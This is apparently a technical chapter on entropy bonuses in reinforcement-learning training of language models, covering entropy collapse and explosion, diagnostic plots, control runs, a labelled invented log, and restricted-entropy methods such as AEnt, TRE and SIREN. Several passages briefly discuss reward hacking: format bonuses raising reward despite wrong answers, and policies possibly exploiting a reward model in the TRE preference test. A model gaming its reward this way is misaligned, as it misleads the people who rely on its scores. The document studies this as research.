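An entropy explosion doesn't always destroy the model. In one of Shen's runs, the entropy term covered only the more likely tokens and had a constant coefficient. Entropy exploded midway through training, and the responses became longer and repeated the same reasoning, but the test scores were about the same as in a run that adjusted the coefficient and kept entropy under control.

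### Why a constant coefficient can lose control

A constant α works against a reward signal that changes during training. In GRPO, the reward doesn't counter the entropy term in groups where every response gets the same reward, and the share of such groups depends on how often the policy succeeds. With 16 responses per prompt, as in Shen's run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, almost every group contains both successes and failures if each response has a 50% chance of success. The share of groups in which every response succeeds is 44% if that chance is 95%, and rises to 85% if it is 99%.

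A balance that holds when the policy solves half its problems can therefore fail once it solves nearly all of them. This may be why Shen's coefficient kept entropy steady early on but no longer did so later, when the scores had levelled off.

The same arithmetic makes an explosion hard to reverse. If noise cuts the success rate to 5%, every response fails in 44% of groups, and at a 1% success rate this rises to 85%. As successes become rarer, there is less to oppose the entropy term, so the noise increases. PPO can reach a similar state because its value network learns to predict failure and the advantages shrink.

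Ordinary GRPO has some protection because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes it reinforce rare successes much more strongly than Dr. GRPO does. A lone success among 16 responses gets an advantage of 3.9 with the division and 0.94 without it.

This can't be the whole explanation. Mistral's training recipe discards every group whose responses all get the same reward. If Rastogi and colleagues used that recipe for the 3B model, every remaining group had a reward signal, and entropy still exploded on mathematics plus code.

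### Does the harm grow with length?

Huang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and PPO. They varied the entropy coefficient (0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01) and the maximum response length in tokens, and compared each run with one that had the same length limit but no entropy term. The runs had no KL penalty. Each task had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, and the model answered every test problem eight times.

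The two milder coefficients improved accuracy with short budgets of 512 tokens on MATH and 32 tokens on Countdown. The strongest coefficient lowered accuracy on Countdown by 30.0 points even at 32 tokens.

Without the entropy term, longer token budgets raised accuracy to 57.04% on MATH and 64.12% on Countdown. With it, the gains from the smaller coefficients disappeared at longer budgets. On MATH, every coefficient lowered accuracy once the budget reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, even α = 0.0001 no longer helped at 512 tokens, and α = 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 points to nearly zero, below the 2.54% the model had scored before any reinforcement learning.

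The losses from the mild coefficients were much smaller. In the main experiments, α = 0.001 lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 0.40 points on MATH with a budget of 8,192 tokens and by 0.92 points on Countdown with 512. A second training run without an entropy term might differ by as much. The same coefficient raised the 7B model's accuracy by 0.14 and 0.22 points on the same tasks and budgets. The length experiment covered only the 1.5B model, so it doesn't show that mild coefficients generally reduce accuracy at long budgets.

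The experiment also changes more than response length. The token budget only sets a maximum, and many responses may end well before it. The Countdown prompt also asks the model to show its work, but 32 tokens leave hardly any room for that, so the model has to discover that it should go almost straight to the equation. Extra randomness could help it discover this, so the gain at 32 tokens might come from a greater need for exploration rather than a lower risk of stray tokens. Comparing problems with short and long solutions under the same budget would better separate the two explanations.

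### Testing the survival formula

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of length with the formula (1 − ε)^T, the chance of avoiding bad tokens for T steps. The table shows how quickly this chance falls.

| ε | 32 tokens | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 60% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 72% | 0.6% | about 0 | about 0 |

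For small ε, the result is approximately e^(−εT), where εT is the expected number of stray tokens. With ε = 0.001, that number is about 0.5 in 512 tokens and about 8 in 8,192.

Treating (1 − ε)^T as the share of responses that can still be correct assumes that a single stray token always ruins the answer. Huang and colleagues say that it often does, and Hu and colleagues likewise argue that one anomalous token can corrupt everything after it. But a model may ignore an odd word, or notice a mistake and correct it. If a stray token ruins the response only with probability q, the chance of avoiding ruin becomes

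(1 − εq)^T

With ε = 0.001 and 8,192 tokens, this is 44% when q is 0.1 and 92% when q is 0.01. The original formula sets q = 1, so for a given ε it gives an upper estimate of the damage. Further errors triggered by the first stray token wouldn't make this estimate too low, because the formula already counts any response with a stray token as lost.

An answer check can reward a response that contains several errors, even when they are errors of reasoning rather than stray tokens. Jiang and colleagues print an example from one of their trained models, on a problem that asks for the sum of the elements of an unknown set. The model starts from a wrong formula and settles on a wrong set. It then checks the result, finds that it doesn't fit, and answers 55 anyway. The answer is correct because the wrong set happens to have the same sum as the right one, so the response would have earned full reward.

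Huang and colleagues' method of sampling test answers raises a further problem for the formula. At each step they drew only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together have at least 70% of the probability. A tail with 0.1% of the probability, or even 10%, is never sampled, so stray tokens at test time can't explain the small losses from mild coefficients. Tail tokens could appear in the test answers only if the policy had become so flat that the plausible tokens had less than 70% of the probability.

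The formula is more relevant to training, where Huang and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary. If a stray token turns a response that would have been correct into a wrong one, the response gets a reward of zero, and the update tends to lower the probability of both its good tokens and the stray one. Longer responses would lead to these misleading updates more often. This could make learning worse even if the finished model never produces a stray token in the test, but none of the experiments here isolates the effect.

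### Whether any coefficient is stable

On a pessimistic reading of these results, an entropy bonus over the whole vocabulary has no stable setting, because any bonus large enough to stop the collapse causes an explosion. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a sequence of this kind from work on one or a few GPUs. The entropy of the first version of a search agent, a model that looks up information over several turns, collapsed at step 30. The chapter after the one on this collapse covers the second and third versions and is titled "The Entropy-Explosion Trap".

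The claim is too strong as a general rule. Huang and colleagues' 7B model trained without trouble with an entropy coefficient of 0.001, and the milder coefficients helped the 1.5B model when budgets were short. In Shen's runs, the best checkpoints trained with the ordinary entropy term scored higher than plain GRPO's on average over six benchmarks, by 0.3 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.9 points with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. These runs also reached plain GRPO's best score in 49 GPU-hours instead of 57 with the first model, and 215 instead of 237 with the second.

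The claim is harder to dismiss if "stable" means that the term holds entropy at a useful level until training ends. Jiang and colleagues' α of 0.001 was safe mainly because it hardly affected entropy. In the sweep by Cui and colleagues, 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve the model. Shen's term helped for a while and then stopped controlling entropy. None of these runs both kept entropy steady to the end and clearly improved accuracy.

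The scores are also weak evidence of stability, because Shen and Jiang et al. both chose the best checkpoint from each run using the same benchmarks on which they reported results. This favours checkpoints from before any late damage. The entropy curve of a full-length run on the actual data mixture is more useful for choosing α. A 100-step trial would have revealed the explosion in Jiang et al.'s run, but Shen's coefficient would have looked stable.

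## Telling which failure a training run has

When entropy starts climbing at step 200, the cause could be too large an entropy coefficient, the way the algorithm penalises failed responses, or even rounding. The plots from a single run narrow down the possible causes, and a few short control runs can usually distinguish between the remaining ones.

### What to plot

The plot of held-out quality is the most important and the only one that takes much work to produce. With a learned reward model, people, or a judge that played no part in training, compare samples from saved checkpoints. With a checker, quality is accuracy on problems outside the training set.

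It helps to test each checkpoint twice, once taking the most likely token at every step and once sampling exactly as in training. A growing gap between the two scores suggests noise in the tail of the token distribution, since only sampling draws tokens from there.

If the task reward has several parts, each needs its own curve, because a format bonus can raise the total even when the answers are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct formatting with a wrong answer as a form of reward hacking in reasoning models.

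The table gives the usual pattern for each failure. Some entries come from the experiments described so far and others are inferences from how the updates work, so one mismatch shouldn't rule out a failure.

| Signal | Over-optimisation | Entropy collapse | Entropy explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Keeps rising | Rises, then levels off | Stalls or falls |
| Held-out quality | Peaks, then falls | Levels off | Stalls or falls, sooner with sampling |
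| Mean entropy | Can go either way | Drops early, stays near zero | Climbs, often within a few dozen steps |
| Entropy across tokens | No fixed pattern | Near zero almost everywhere | High at most positions |
| KL to the reference model | Large and still growing | Grows, then slows | Grows quickly as noise spreads |
| KL between updates | May rise | Shrinks | Jumps |
| Response length | Drifts towards what the reward model favours | Often settles | Often runs to the limit |
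| Probability outside the top tokens | Usually small | Almost none | Rises, sometimes before mean entropy does |

A rise in KL between updates is weak evidence of failure by itself, since it also occurred in Çağatan and Akgün's good runs with an entropy term. KL to the reference model measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the change was useful.

When a program checks the answers, it also helps to compare accuracy on a single attempt with the share of problems solved in at least one of many attempts. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that collapse often raises the first and lowers the second. If a run shows this pattern, the policy is losing answers it used to find.

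### Why mean entropy misleads

Two very different policies can both average 0.22 nats of entropy per token. The first is certain at four steps out of five and chooses evenly among three equally good options at the fifth. The second puts 98.7% on one token at every step and spreads the other 1.3% evenly over a vocabulary of 152,064. In a 500-token response, the first policy makes about 100 real choices and no mistakes. The second produces about six random tokens, and only about one response in 600 has none.

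The median distinguishes the two policies, because it is zero for the first and 0.22 nats for the second. The probability outside the top 20 tokens also distinguishes them, because it is zero for the first and 1.3% for the second.

Averaging over a batch causes a similar problem. Suppose 15 responses have 500 tokens each at 0.2 nats per token, and one has degenerated into 3,000 tokens at 3 nats. The average over all tokens is 1.0 nats, five times the normal level, although 15 of the 16 responses are fine. Logging entropy per response would show that only one has degenerated.

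Even a good measure of spread can miss a loss of variety. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked which tokens had high entropy while training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. At step 20 these included "wait" and "perhaps", which often mark a change of mind. By step 80 formulaic tokens such as "so" and "let" had become more common among them, and later entropy stayed high while accuracy stopped improving. The remaining uncertainty was probably over less important choices. Listing the most frequent high-entropy tokens every 50 steps is enough to spot this shift.

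### Explosions without an entropy term

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit, typically from 0.2 to 0.28, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. It has no entropy term but can still raise entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that when a 32-billion-parameter model was trained with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps by writing code, entropy was 298% higher at the best checkpoint than at the start.

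That run also shows that a large rise in entropy isn't necessarily a failure. DAPO completed 73% of the normal test tasks, while GRPO, whose entropy fell by 57%, completed 67%. Both completion rates are averages over three runs.

Wu and colleagues saw a less useful rise in entropy. Under DAPO, it spiked between steps 10 and 80, and after step 100 it stayed high and volatile while accuracy levelled off. When they split the entropy by the sign of the advantage, they found that most of the growth came from responses with negative advantages.

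One proposed cause of rising entropy is the baseline. GRPO and DAPO subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the standard deviation, so if 2 of 16 responses succeed, each of the 14 failures gets an advantage of −0.38. Some of those failures are reasonable attempts with high probability under the policy, and making them less likely flattens the distribution.

An ablation supports part of this. With the upper clipping limit at 0.28, removing the updates from failures on hard prompts worked nearly as well as the full method of changing the baseline. With the limit at 0.20, where collapse was the greater danger, removing the updates from successes on easy prompts helped more.

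Wu and colleagues' proof that a higher baseline always produces more entropy after the next update is less convincing, because it uses a formula that holds only when the advantages average zero. The appendix of *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that a constant baseline cancels out in an exact on-policy gradient, so it can't affect entropy on average. Changing the baseline did reduce entropy in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so the effect probably comes from something that breaks the cancellation, such as clipping or DAPO's discarding of groups with equal rewards.

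#### Eruptions in agents

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) describe a different pattern in agents, which take many steps and call tools to finish a task. They trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based world, online shopping, and question answering with a search engine. Entropy fell while the agent learned the required format, then shot up, subsided and shot up again.

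The paper's written objective has no entropy term, but it also omits a KL loss that the paper's settings include, so this is less direct evidence than the DAPO runs. The KL loss, with a coefficient of 0.01 on the household and shopping tasks, didn't prevent the eruptions.

One explanation is that penalizing an agent's failed attempts also makes its successful ones less likely, because the network represents the two very similarly once the agent has learned the format.

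A toy case with two attempts shows when this does harm. The good attempt has an advantage of +1 and a log-probability gradient of length 1. The bad one has an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 2, perhaps because it ran for more steps. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.9, one update changes the good attempt's log-probability in proportion to

1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 × 2 = −0.8

The good attempt becomes less likely even though the update rewarded it. With a cosine of 0.3, the result is +0.4 and the good attempt becomes more likely. So the harm occurs only when the failures' gradients are both similar to the good attempt's and larger.

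When valid attempts that the policy was likely to make lose probability, the distribution flattens and entropy rises. The policy then samples more varied attempts, which interfere less with each other, and learning recovers. As the policy concentrates on the attempts that work, its samples become similar again and the cycle restarts.

Li and colleagues measured the overlap between gradients just before and after one spike in a shopping agent. Before the spike, the gradients of attempts with low advantages overlapped more with those of the rest of their group. Afterwards, this pattern mostly disappeared. They also added a loss that trains the network to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and the spikes became smaller. Over three runs, the added loss raised a 3-billion-parameter model's shopping success from 67.1% to 77.0%, but a 7-billion-parameter model gained only 0.8 points, well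 within the variation between runs.

The visible signs are repeated sentences and hallucination, which in the shopping task meant selecting product attributes that weren't on the page. Both increased during eruptions and could persist afterward, because an attempt that repeats itself and still succeeds gets the full reward. These problems may therefore remain after entropy returns to normal, so it helps to count duplicated sentences in every saved batch. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter shopping agent's reward fell to zero after an eruption and the run never recovered.

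Li and colleagues regard these surges as specific to agents, since entropy in single-turn reasoning usually falls and stays low. But Wu and colleagues' early spike occurred in single-turn mathematics, so entropy can surge without an agent, although that spike may have required DAPO's higher clipping limit.

It helps to plot the average log-probability of successful responses. If it falls while entropy rises, training is taking probability away from those responses. An entropy term can also cause this, so the plot alone doesn't identify the cause.

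### Rounding as a cause

Clipping depends on the ratio between a token's new and old probability. Common training software computes this ratio from log-probabilities rounded to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Near a log-probability of −10, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/16 apart, so two rounding errors can shift the ratio by about 6%, which can be enough to push a token over a 20% clipping limit.

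*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* shows that the rounding errors don't quite cancel, leaving the ratio too high on average. Tokens gaining probability therefore reach the upper clipping limit too early, and tokens losing it reach the lower one too late. Both effects reduce entropy. Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens.

Fixing the rounding and also moving training to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, reversed the entropy trend under DAPO. Averaged over three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, entropy rose rapidly instead of collapsing. The clipping bias may not be the main reason, since the paper's formula puts it at only about 0.03% at a log-probability of −10. FP16 also brought the training code's probabilities closer to those of the software that generates the responses, which could matter more.

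A coefficient tuned with rounded log-probabilities may therefore be too large after a software upgrade. Checking for the clipping error requires no training, only recomputing the ratios for a saved batch with 32-bit log-probabilities and counting the tokens whose clipping status changes. The rounding had no measurable effect on methods that make one update per batch without clipping, such as RLOO.

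### Control runs, from cheapest to most expensive

When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma suggests first checking plots of entropy, the spread of rewards and response length. If more than one explanation still fits, the next step is to change one thing and train again. Each new run can start from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, use the same data order, and stop soon after the point where the original run failed. Repeating the original run with another seed shows how much runs differ when only the seed changes.

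| Control | If the failure disappears | If the failure remains |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of zero | The entropy term contributes to it | Look at the reward, advantages, clipping and precision |
| Half the learning rate | Large or noisy updates contribute to it | The objective leads there, and a lower rate only delays it |
| Opposite sign | Rising entropy probably contributes to it | Entropy is a symptom, or something else outweighs the term |
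| Same coefficient, other data | The safe coefficient depends on the data | Suspect the coefficient itself, the algorithm or the code |

These readings are inferences from how training works. The Pythia experiments included a coefficient of zero and one with the opposite sign, but nobody seems to have published the whole set for one failing run.

Resuming from a checkpoint with the entropy coefficient set to zero takes the least work because there is nothing to tune. If the result is as good as the original run was before it failed, the simplest decision is to drop the term. If the failure remains, ruling out the entropy term takes another run with the coefficient at zero from the start, because the checkpoint already contains the term's effects.

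A run with half the learning rate needs about twice as many steps to move as far from the reference model, so the fair comparison is at the same KL divergence from that model. The learning rate scales the reward and entropy gradients equally, so changing it doesn't correct an imbalance between them.

Testing the entropy coefficient with the opposite sign may take several attempts, since in the Pythia experiments only some strengths worked, and only for the 1B model. If training is stable with the opposite sign but not with a coefficient of zero, something other than the entropy term is raising entropy, and the penalty is only counteracting that increase.

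Changing the data takes the most compute because the new mix also needs its own run with an entropy coefficient of zero. It can still be worth doing, since the entropy of Mistral's 3B model exploded only when the data included code.

### An invented log, worked through

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics using GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt and an entropy term in the loss. They measure held-out accuracy by having the model generate the most likely token at each step. The last column gives the share of groups in which every response earned the same reward.

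| Step | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Mean entropy | Tail probability | Length | Equal-reward groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 43% | 0.30 | 0.01% | 850 | 20% |
| 100 | 63% | 58% | 0.20 | 0.01% | 900 | 33% |
| 200 | 70% | 64% | 0.19 | 0.05% | 950 | 45% |
| 250 | 61% | 64% | 0.24 | 0.3% | 1,000 | 35% |
| 300 | 22% | 58% | 0.50 | 2% | 1,200 | 30% |

An alarm set to trigger when mean entropy passed its starting value would not have gone off until after step 250, but the tail had already grown fivefold by step 200, when mean entropy was at its lowest.

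Over-optimisation doesn't explain this run, because training accuracy falls before held-out accuracy does. At step 250, training accuracy has dropped nine points and held-out accuracy hasn't changed. The main difference between the two measurements is that training samples from the whole vocabulary, so stray tokens are probably causing the drop. A 1,000-token response now contains about three of them.

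The size of the entropy rise also fits. Probability spread evenly over the tail contributes about 0.01 nats when it totals 0.05% and about 0.06 nats when it totals 0.3%. That difference of about 0.05 nats accounts for the whole rise from 0.19 to 0.24, so the policy hasn't spread more probability over plausible alternatives.

The team recomputes the ratios for the batch at step 200 in 32-bit precision, and almost no clipping decisions change. It then restarts from step 150 with the entropy coefficient set to zero. At step 300 the tail is still at 0.05% and training accuracy is 71%, so the entropy term is contributing to the failure. If the tail had grown, the team would next have examined the penalties on failed responses as a possible cause.

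At half the learning rate, the tail reaches 0.3% at about step 350 instead of step 250, but at the same KL divergence from the reference model as in the original run. The lower rate has only delayed the failure. The team doesn't test the opposite sign because the run with a coefficient of zero already provided evidence that the term is involved.

Finally, the team tries the original coefficient on harder problems, where only 15% of groups have equal rewards. The tail stays small for 600 steps, as it does on these problems with a coefficient of zero. So the coefficient probably became too large on the original problems once nearly half the groups had equal rewards.

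## Fixes that limit the entropy term to plausible outputs

Several methods keep the entropy term but reward diversity only among outputs that already look plausible, which excludes the tail of unlikely ones. AEnt, TRE and SIREN do this at each next-token step, and their experiments mostly use tasks whose answers can be checked. Preference matching does this for whole responses scored by a learned reward model.

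### What the restriction removes

Let S be the set of plausible tokens at one step. A restricted entropy term first rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and then takes the entropy of the result:

π_S(a) = π(a) / m, where m is the total probability of S

H_S = −Σ π_S(a) log π_S(a), summed over S

The full entropy splits into three parts:

H = m · H_S + (1 − m) · H_tail + h(m)

H_tail is the entropy among the excluded tokens, and h(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) is the uncertainty about whether the next token comes from S. The restricted term keeps H_S and drops H_tail and h(m).

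In the earlier example, the three plausible tokens had probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.0299, and the remaining 0.0001 was spread over 152,061 others. In the table, the others' total probability grows while the plausible tokens keep the same proportions to one another.

| Tail probability | Full entropy | Restricted entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| 1% | 0.557 | 0.386 |
| 10% | 1.866 | 0.386 |

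The full and restricted entropies are nearly equal at first. As a tenth of the probability shifts to implausible outputs, the full entropy rises by almost 1.5 nats, while the restricted entropy doesn't change. The restricted entropy also has a much lower maximum, 1.1 nats instead of 11.9.

This allows a larger coefficient. Suppose S contains 20 tokens, of which 5 are good and earn a reward of 1. Good and bad tokens then have equal total probability at α = 1/log(15/5), or 0.91. Over the whole vocabulary, they were equal at α = 0.097.

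The restricted entropy term no longer directly rewards a larger tail, but it doesn't penalise one either. A network can raise H_S by shrinking all its logits, because that flattens the distribution over plausible tokens. In the example, shrinking them by 10% raises H_S from 0.386 to 0.463 but also makes the tail eight times as large. Only the reward or a KL penalty counteracts this growth in the tail.

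### AEnt: a smaller vocabulary and a moving coefficient

At each step Shen's AEnt ranks the tokens by probability, drops the bottom fraction p, and adds the entropy of the rest to the GRPO objective. It also adjusts α during training to keep this entropy within a band:

```
if H_S < H_low:   alpha = alpha + kappa * (H_low - H_S)
if H_S > H_high:  alpha = alpha - kappa * (H_S - H_high)
alpha = clip(alpha, alpha_min, alpha_max)
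```

| Model | p | Band for H_S | Starting α | Range of α | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.0006 to 0.009 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.0003 | 0.00004 to 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 to 0.005 | 0.001 |

With the first model's settings, if entropy falls to 0.05 nats, α rises by 0.0002 per step and takes 35 steps to go from 0.002 to its upper limit. If entropy jumps to 1 nat, α drops to its lower limit in a single step. The rule therefore lowers α much faster than it raises it, but the entropy term never switches off because the lower limit is above zero. For the 7B model, the lower edge of the band is zero, which entropy can't fall below, so the rule can only reduce α.

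The adjustment starts in the second or third pass through the data. The next table gives the accuracy of each run's best checkpoint, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Ordinary entropy term | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

AEnt came first on all three models. With the first model, its scores kept improving after about step 175, when the other two methods levelled off. AEnt reached plain GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours with the first model, where GRPO took 57, and in 186 with the second, where GRPO took 237. It reached its own best scores in 69 and 275 GPU-hours.

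It is less clear why AEnt works. If p is the fraction of tokens dropped, as the paper's wording suggests, then p = 0.33 keeps about 102,000 tokens of a 152,064-token vocabulary. The maximum possible entropy falls only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats, and the dropped tokens already had almost no probability. AEnt's entropy term would then be nearly the same as an ordinary one, and the moving coefficient should matter more than the restriction. Yet Shen's constant-coefficient run, whose entropy exploded, scored about the same. The moving coefficient therefore seems to explain the stability, but neither it nor the restriction clearly explains the higher scores.

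Shen also varied p and found that AEnt beat the baselines at each value tried. Shen recommends raising p until performance drops, because a larger p removes more of the tail but may also remove valuable tokens.

### TRE: the top two tokens or the top 99%

Huang and colleagues restrict the set far more. TRE-K keeps the K most likely tokens, with K = 2 in the main experiments. TRE-P keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least P = 0.99. Both versions then scale the entropy up:

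loss for a step = policy loss − α · (log V / log |S|) · H_S

V is the vocabulary size and |S| the number of tokens kept. The scaling gives the bonus the same maximum, log V, as ordinary entropy. When S contains a single token, the bonus is zero. (The pseudocode in the paper leaves out the minus sign, so copying it literally would train the policy towards lower entropy.)

In the worked example, TRE-P keeps all three plausible tokens because the first two have a total probability of only 0.97. TRE-K keeps the first two, whose restricted entropy is 0.26 nats.

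The scaling factor makes the term much stronger than its coefficient alone would. The factor is 17.2 for two tokens, 10.9 for three and 2.6 for a hundred. With α = 0.001, which every TRE run used, the effective coefficient on H_S is 0.017 for TRE-K. An ordinary entropy term with a coefficient of 0.01 caused an entropy explosion in Cui and colleagues' tests, so the restriction probably lets the policy tolerate a stronger entropy term.

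It also means that comparing TRE with an ordinary entropy term at the same α changes two things. The table shows this comparison for models trained with PPO and no KL penalty. The first four result columns show accuracy, and the last two show the reward model's average score on general instructions.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 1.5B | Countdown, 7B | Reward, 1.5B | Reward, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
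| PPO | 57.04% | 73.52% | 64.12% | 72.38% | 3.24 | 2.88 |
| PPO with ordinary entropy | 56.64% | 73.66% | 63.20% | 72.60% | 3.19 | 2.87 |
| TRE-K | 58.26% | 74.29% | 66.28% | 74.76% | 3.82 | 2.97 |
| TRE-P | 58.28% | 74.27% | 66.96% | 75.30% | 3.88 | 3.03 |

The gains over PPO on checkable tasks are consistent but small, between 0.75 and 2.92 points. Cui and colleagues' KL-Cov, which replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty on selected tokens, came within 0.05 points of TRE-P on MATH with the smaller model and beat TRE-K on Countdown. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a bonus over likely tokens beat no bonus by only 0.2 points.

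#### The preference test

The results in the reward columns are the closest to RLHF for any of these token-level methods. Huang and colleagues call the task "Helpful and Harmless", but the prompts come from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They trained a reward model for each policy size on the full dataset, then used that model both to train and to grade the policy. TRE-P improved the 1.5B model's score by 0.64, about four times KL-Cov's gain.

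Over-optimisation would also raise this score, and there are signs that it may have occurred. The smaller reward model's scores ranged from −3.5 to 4.0, with an average of about 0 on its training data. The TRE-P policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 0.004, averaged 3.88, which is close to the top of that range. Plain PPO's score of 3.24 is suspicious for the same reason.

Huang and colleagues treat the reward as the true objective and put reward hacking outside the paper's scope. Their experiment has no KL penalty and no independent judge, so it shows that TRE is better at finding outputs the reward model scores highly, but it is unknown whether those outputs are better answers or better exploits. Having people or an unrelated judge compare the same checkpoints would settle this with little extra work.

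#### How wide to make the set

On the 1.5B model, K = 2 outperformed K = 5 and K = 10 on all three tasks, with Countdown accuracy falling from 66.28% at K = 2 to 65.04% at K = 10. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger set reintroduces noise. But the scaling factor also falls from 17.2 to 5.2 as K increases from 2 to 10, so the larger sets had a weaker bonus. TRE-P performed better at 0.99 than at 0.9 or 0.999, and its Countdown accuracy at 0.999 was 65.7%.

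Because K is fixed, TRE-K pushes the second most likely token towards the same probability as the first even at steps with only one sensible token, such as a closing bracket. On Countdown, the average probability of the most likely token dropped to about 0.67 in the middle of training with TRE-K, compared with 0.99 for PPO. With TRE-P, it fluctuated early on but recovered and settled at about 0.9, probably because TRE-P switches off wherever one token has 99% of the probability. This also means that TRE-P can't make other tokens more likely once the policy has become that certain.

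### SIREN: selected tokens at selected steps

SIREN, from Jiang and colleagues, narrows the bonus in two ways and then replaces it with a penalty for leaving a target. It works on a batch of responses as follows:

1. At each step, keep the smallest set of top tokens with total probability p. Jiang and colleagues call this set the "policy nucleus". Compute H_S over it.
2. Within each response, keep only the steps where H_S is at or above the response's τ-quantile. These tend to be steps that set the direction of the argument.
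3. Average H_S over the selected steps in the batch.
4. Subtract α · (average H_S − anchor)² from the objective. The anchor is the same average, measured at the first training step.

The penalty has the same gradient as an ordinary entropy bonus with a coefficient of 2α · (anchor − average H_S). With α = 0.005, the coefficient is 0.005 when entropy is 0.5 nats below the anchor and 0.001 when it is 0.1 nats below. When entropy is above the anchor, the coefficient is negative and lowers entropy, which AEnt's coefficient can't do.

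The selected tokens include "Given", "To", "Consider" and "Answer", along with mathematical terms such as "product" and "equation". The paper gives no values for p or τ, so anyone reproducing the method has to consult the code.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN averaged 46.1% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for Dr. GRPO alone and 44.5% with an ordinary entropy term. The gain was larger when Jiang and colleagues took the most common answer from 8 or 32 attempts, with SIREN scoring 54.6% and the best competing method 49.8%. More than half of that lead comes from solving four more problems on AIME24 and AIME25, which are small but count as much in the average as the larger benchmarks. SIREN also had the best averages with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, though Llama reached only 8.7% on single attempts.

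The ablations on the 7B model are more informative than the headline scores.

| Version | Most common answer | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full SIREN | 54.6% | 46.1% |
| Without the token restriction | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| Without the selection of steps | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| Anchor only, with neither restriction | 52.3% | 43.6% |
| Both restrictions, without the anchor | 44.3% | 30.6% |

Removing the anchor did by far the most damage. Jiang and colleagues lowered the coefficient to 0.0001 for that run to keep entropy from exploding, but it still rose far too high. This is strong evidence that restricting an entropy bonus to plausible tokens doesn't make it safe, and it is consistent with AEnt's constant-coefficient run. Part of the cause may be that the average covers only the selected steps, so each gets more weight than in an average over the whole response.

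For the most common answer, using either restriction alone with the anchor did worse than using neither, but using both did best. The scores are reported without any measure of spread, so this could be a real interaction between the restrictions or just variation between runs.

SIREN's regularization strength, α, still needs tuning. At α = 0.001, SIREN hardly affected entropy. At 0.005, entropy stayed substantial early in training, rose slightly between steps 50 and 80, and then settled above the baselines' level.

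### Preference matching: entropy over whole responses

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, add entropy because they want the policy to reproduce the range of human preferences. They argue that the KL penalty prevents this.

#### How a KL penalty can erase a minority preference

Suppose a prompt asks for a drink suggestion, and 70% of annotators prefer the answer "coffee" to the answer "tea". Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy's odds for the two answers are

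policy odds = reference odds × (human odds)^(1/β)

With β = 1 and a reference model that already gives coffee odds of 9 to 1, the odds become 9 × 2.33 = 21, so coffee gets 95%. If the reference model gives tea odds of 99 to 1, coffee gets 2.3%, although most people prefer it. A small β also distorts the result. With a neutral reference and β = 0.1, the human odds of 2.33 become about 4,800 to 1. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy gives almost no probability to a minority preference, even with a perfect reward model.

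They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that response length is the cause. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1, so at 1 nat per token a response that is 10 tokens longer is about 22,000 times less likely.

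#### Why the coefficient must be 1

To find a term that avoids this bias, Xiao and colleagues look for a function R(π) to add to the reward. The best policy should give each response a probability proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the Bradley-Terry odds. For a maximum of Σ π(r + R(π)) with the probabilities summing to 1, every response must satisfy

r + R(π) + π · R′(π) = constant

At the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this turns the condition into

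d/dπ [π · R(π)] = −log π + constant

and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only constants to the expected objective, so they don't affect the optimum. The remaining term is −log π with a coefficient of 1, and its average is the entropy. An entropy bonus is therefore the only term of this kind that matches preferences, and a KL penalty matches them only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform.

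The coefficient of 1 is correct when the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Many training programs normalise the scores, which changes the correct coefficient.

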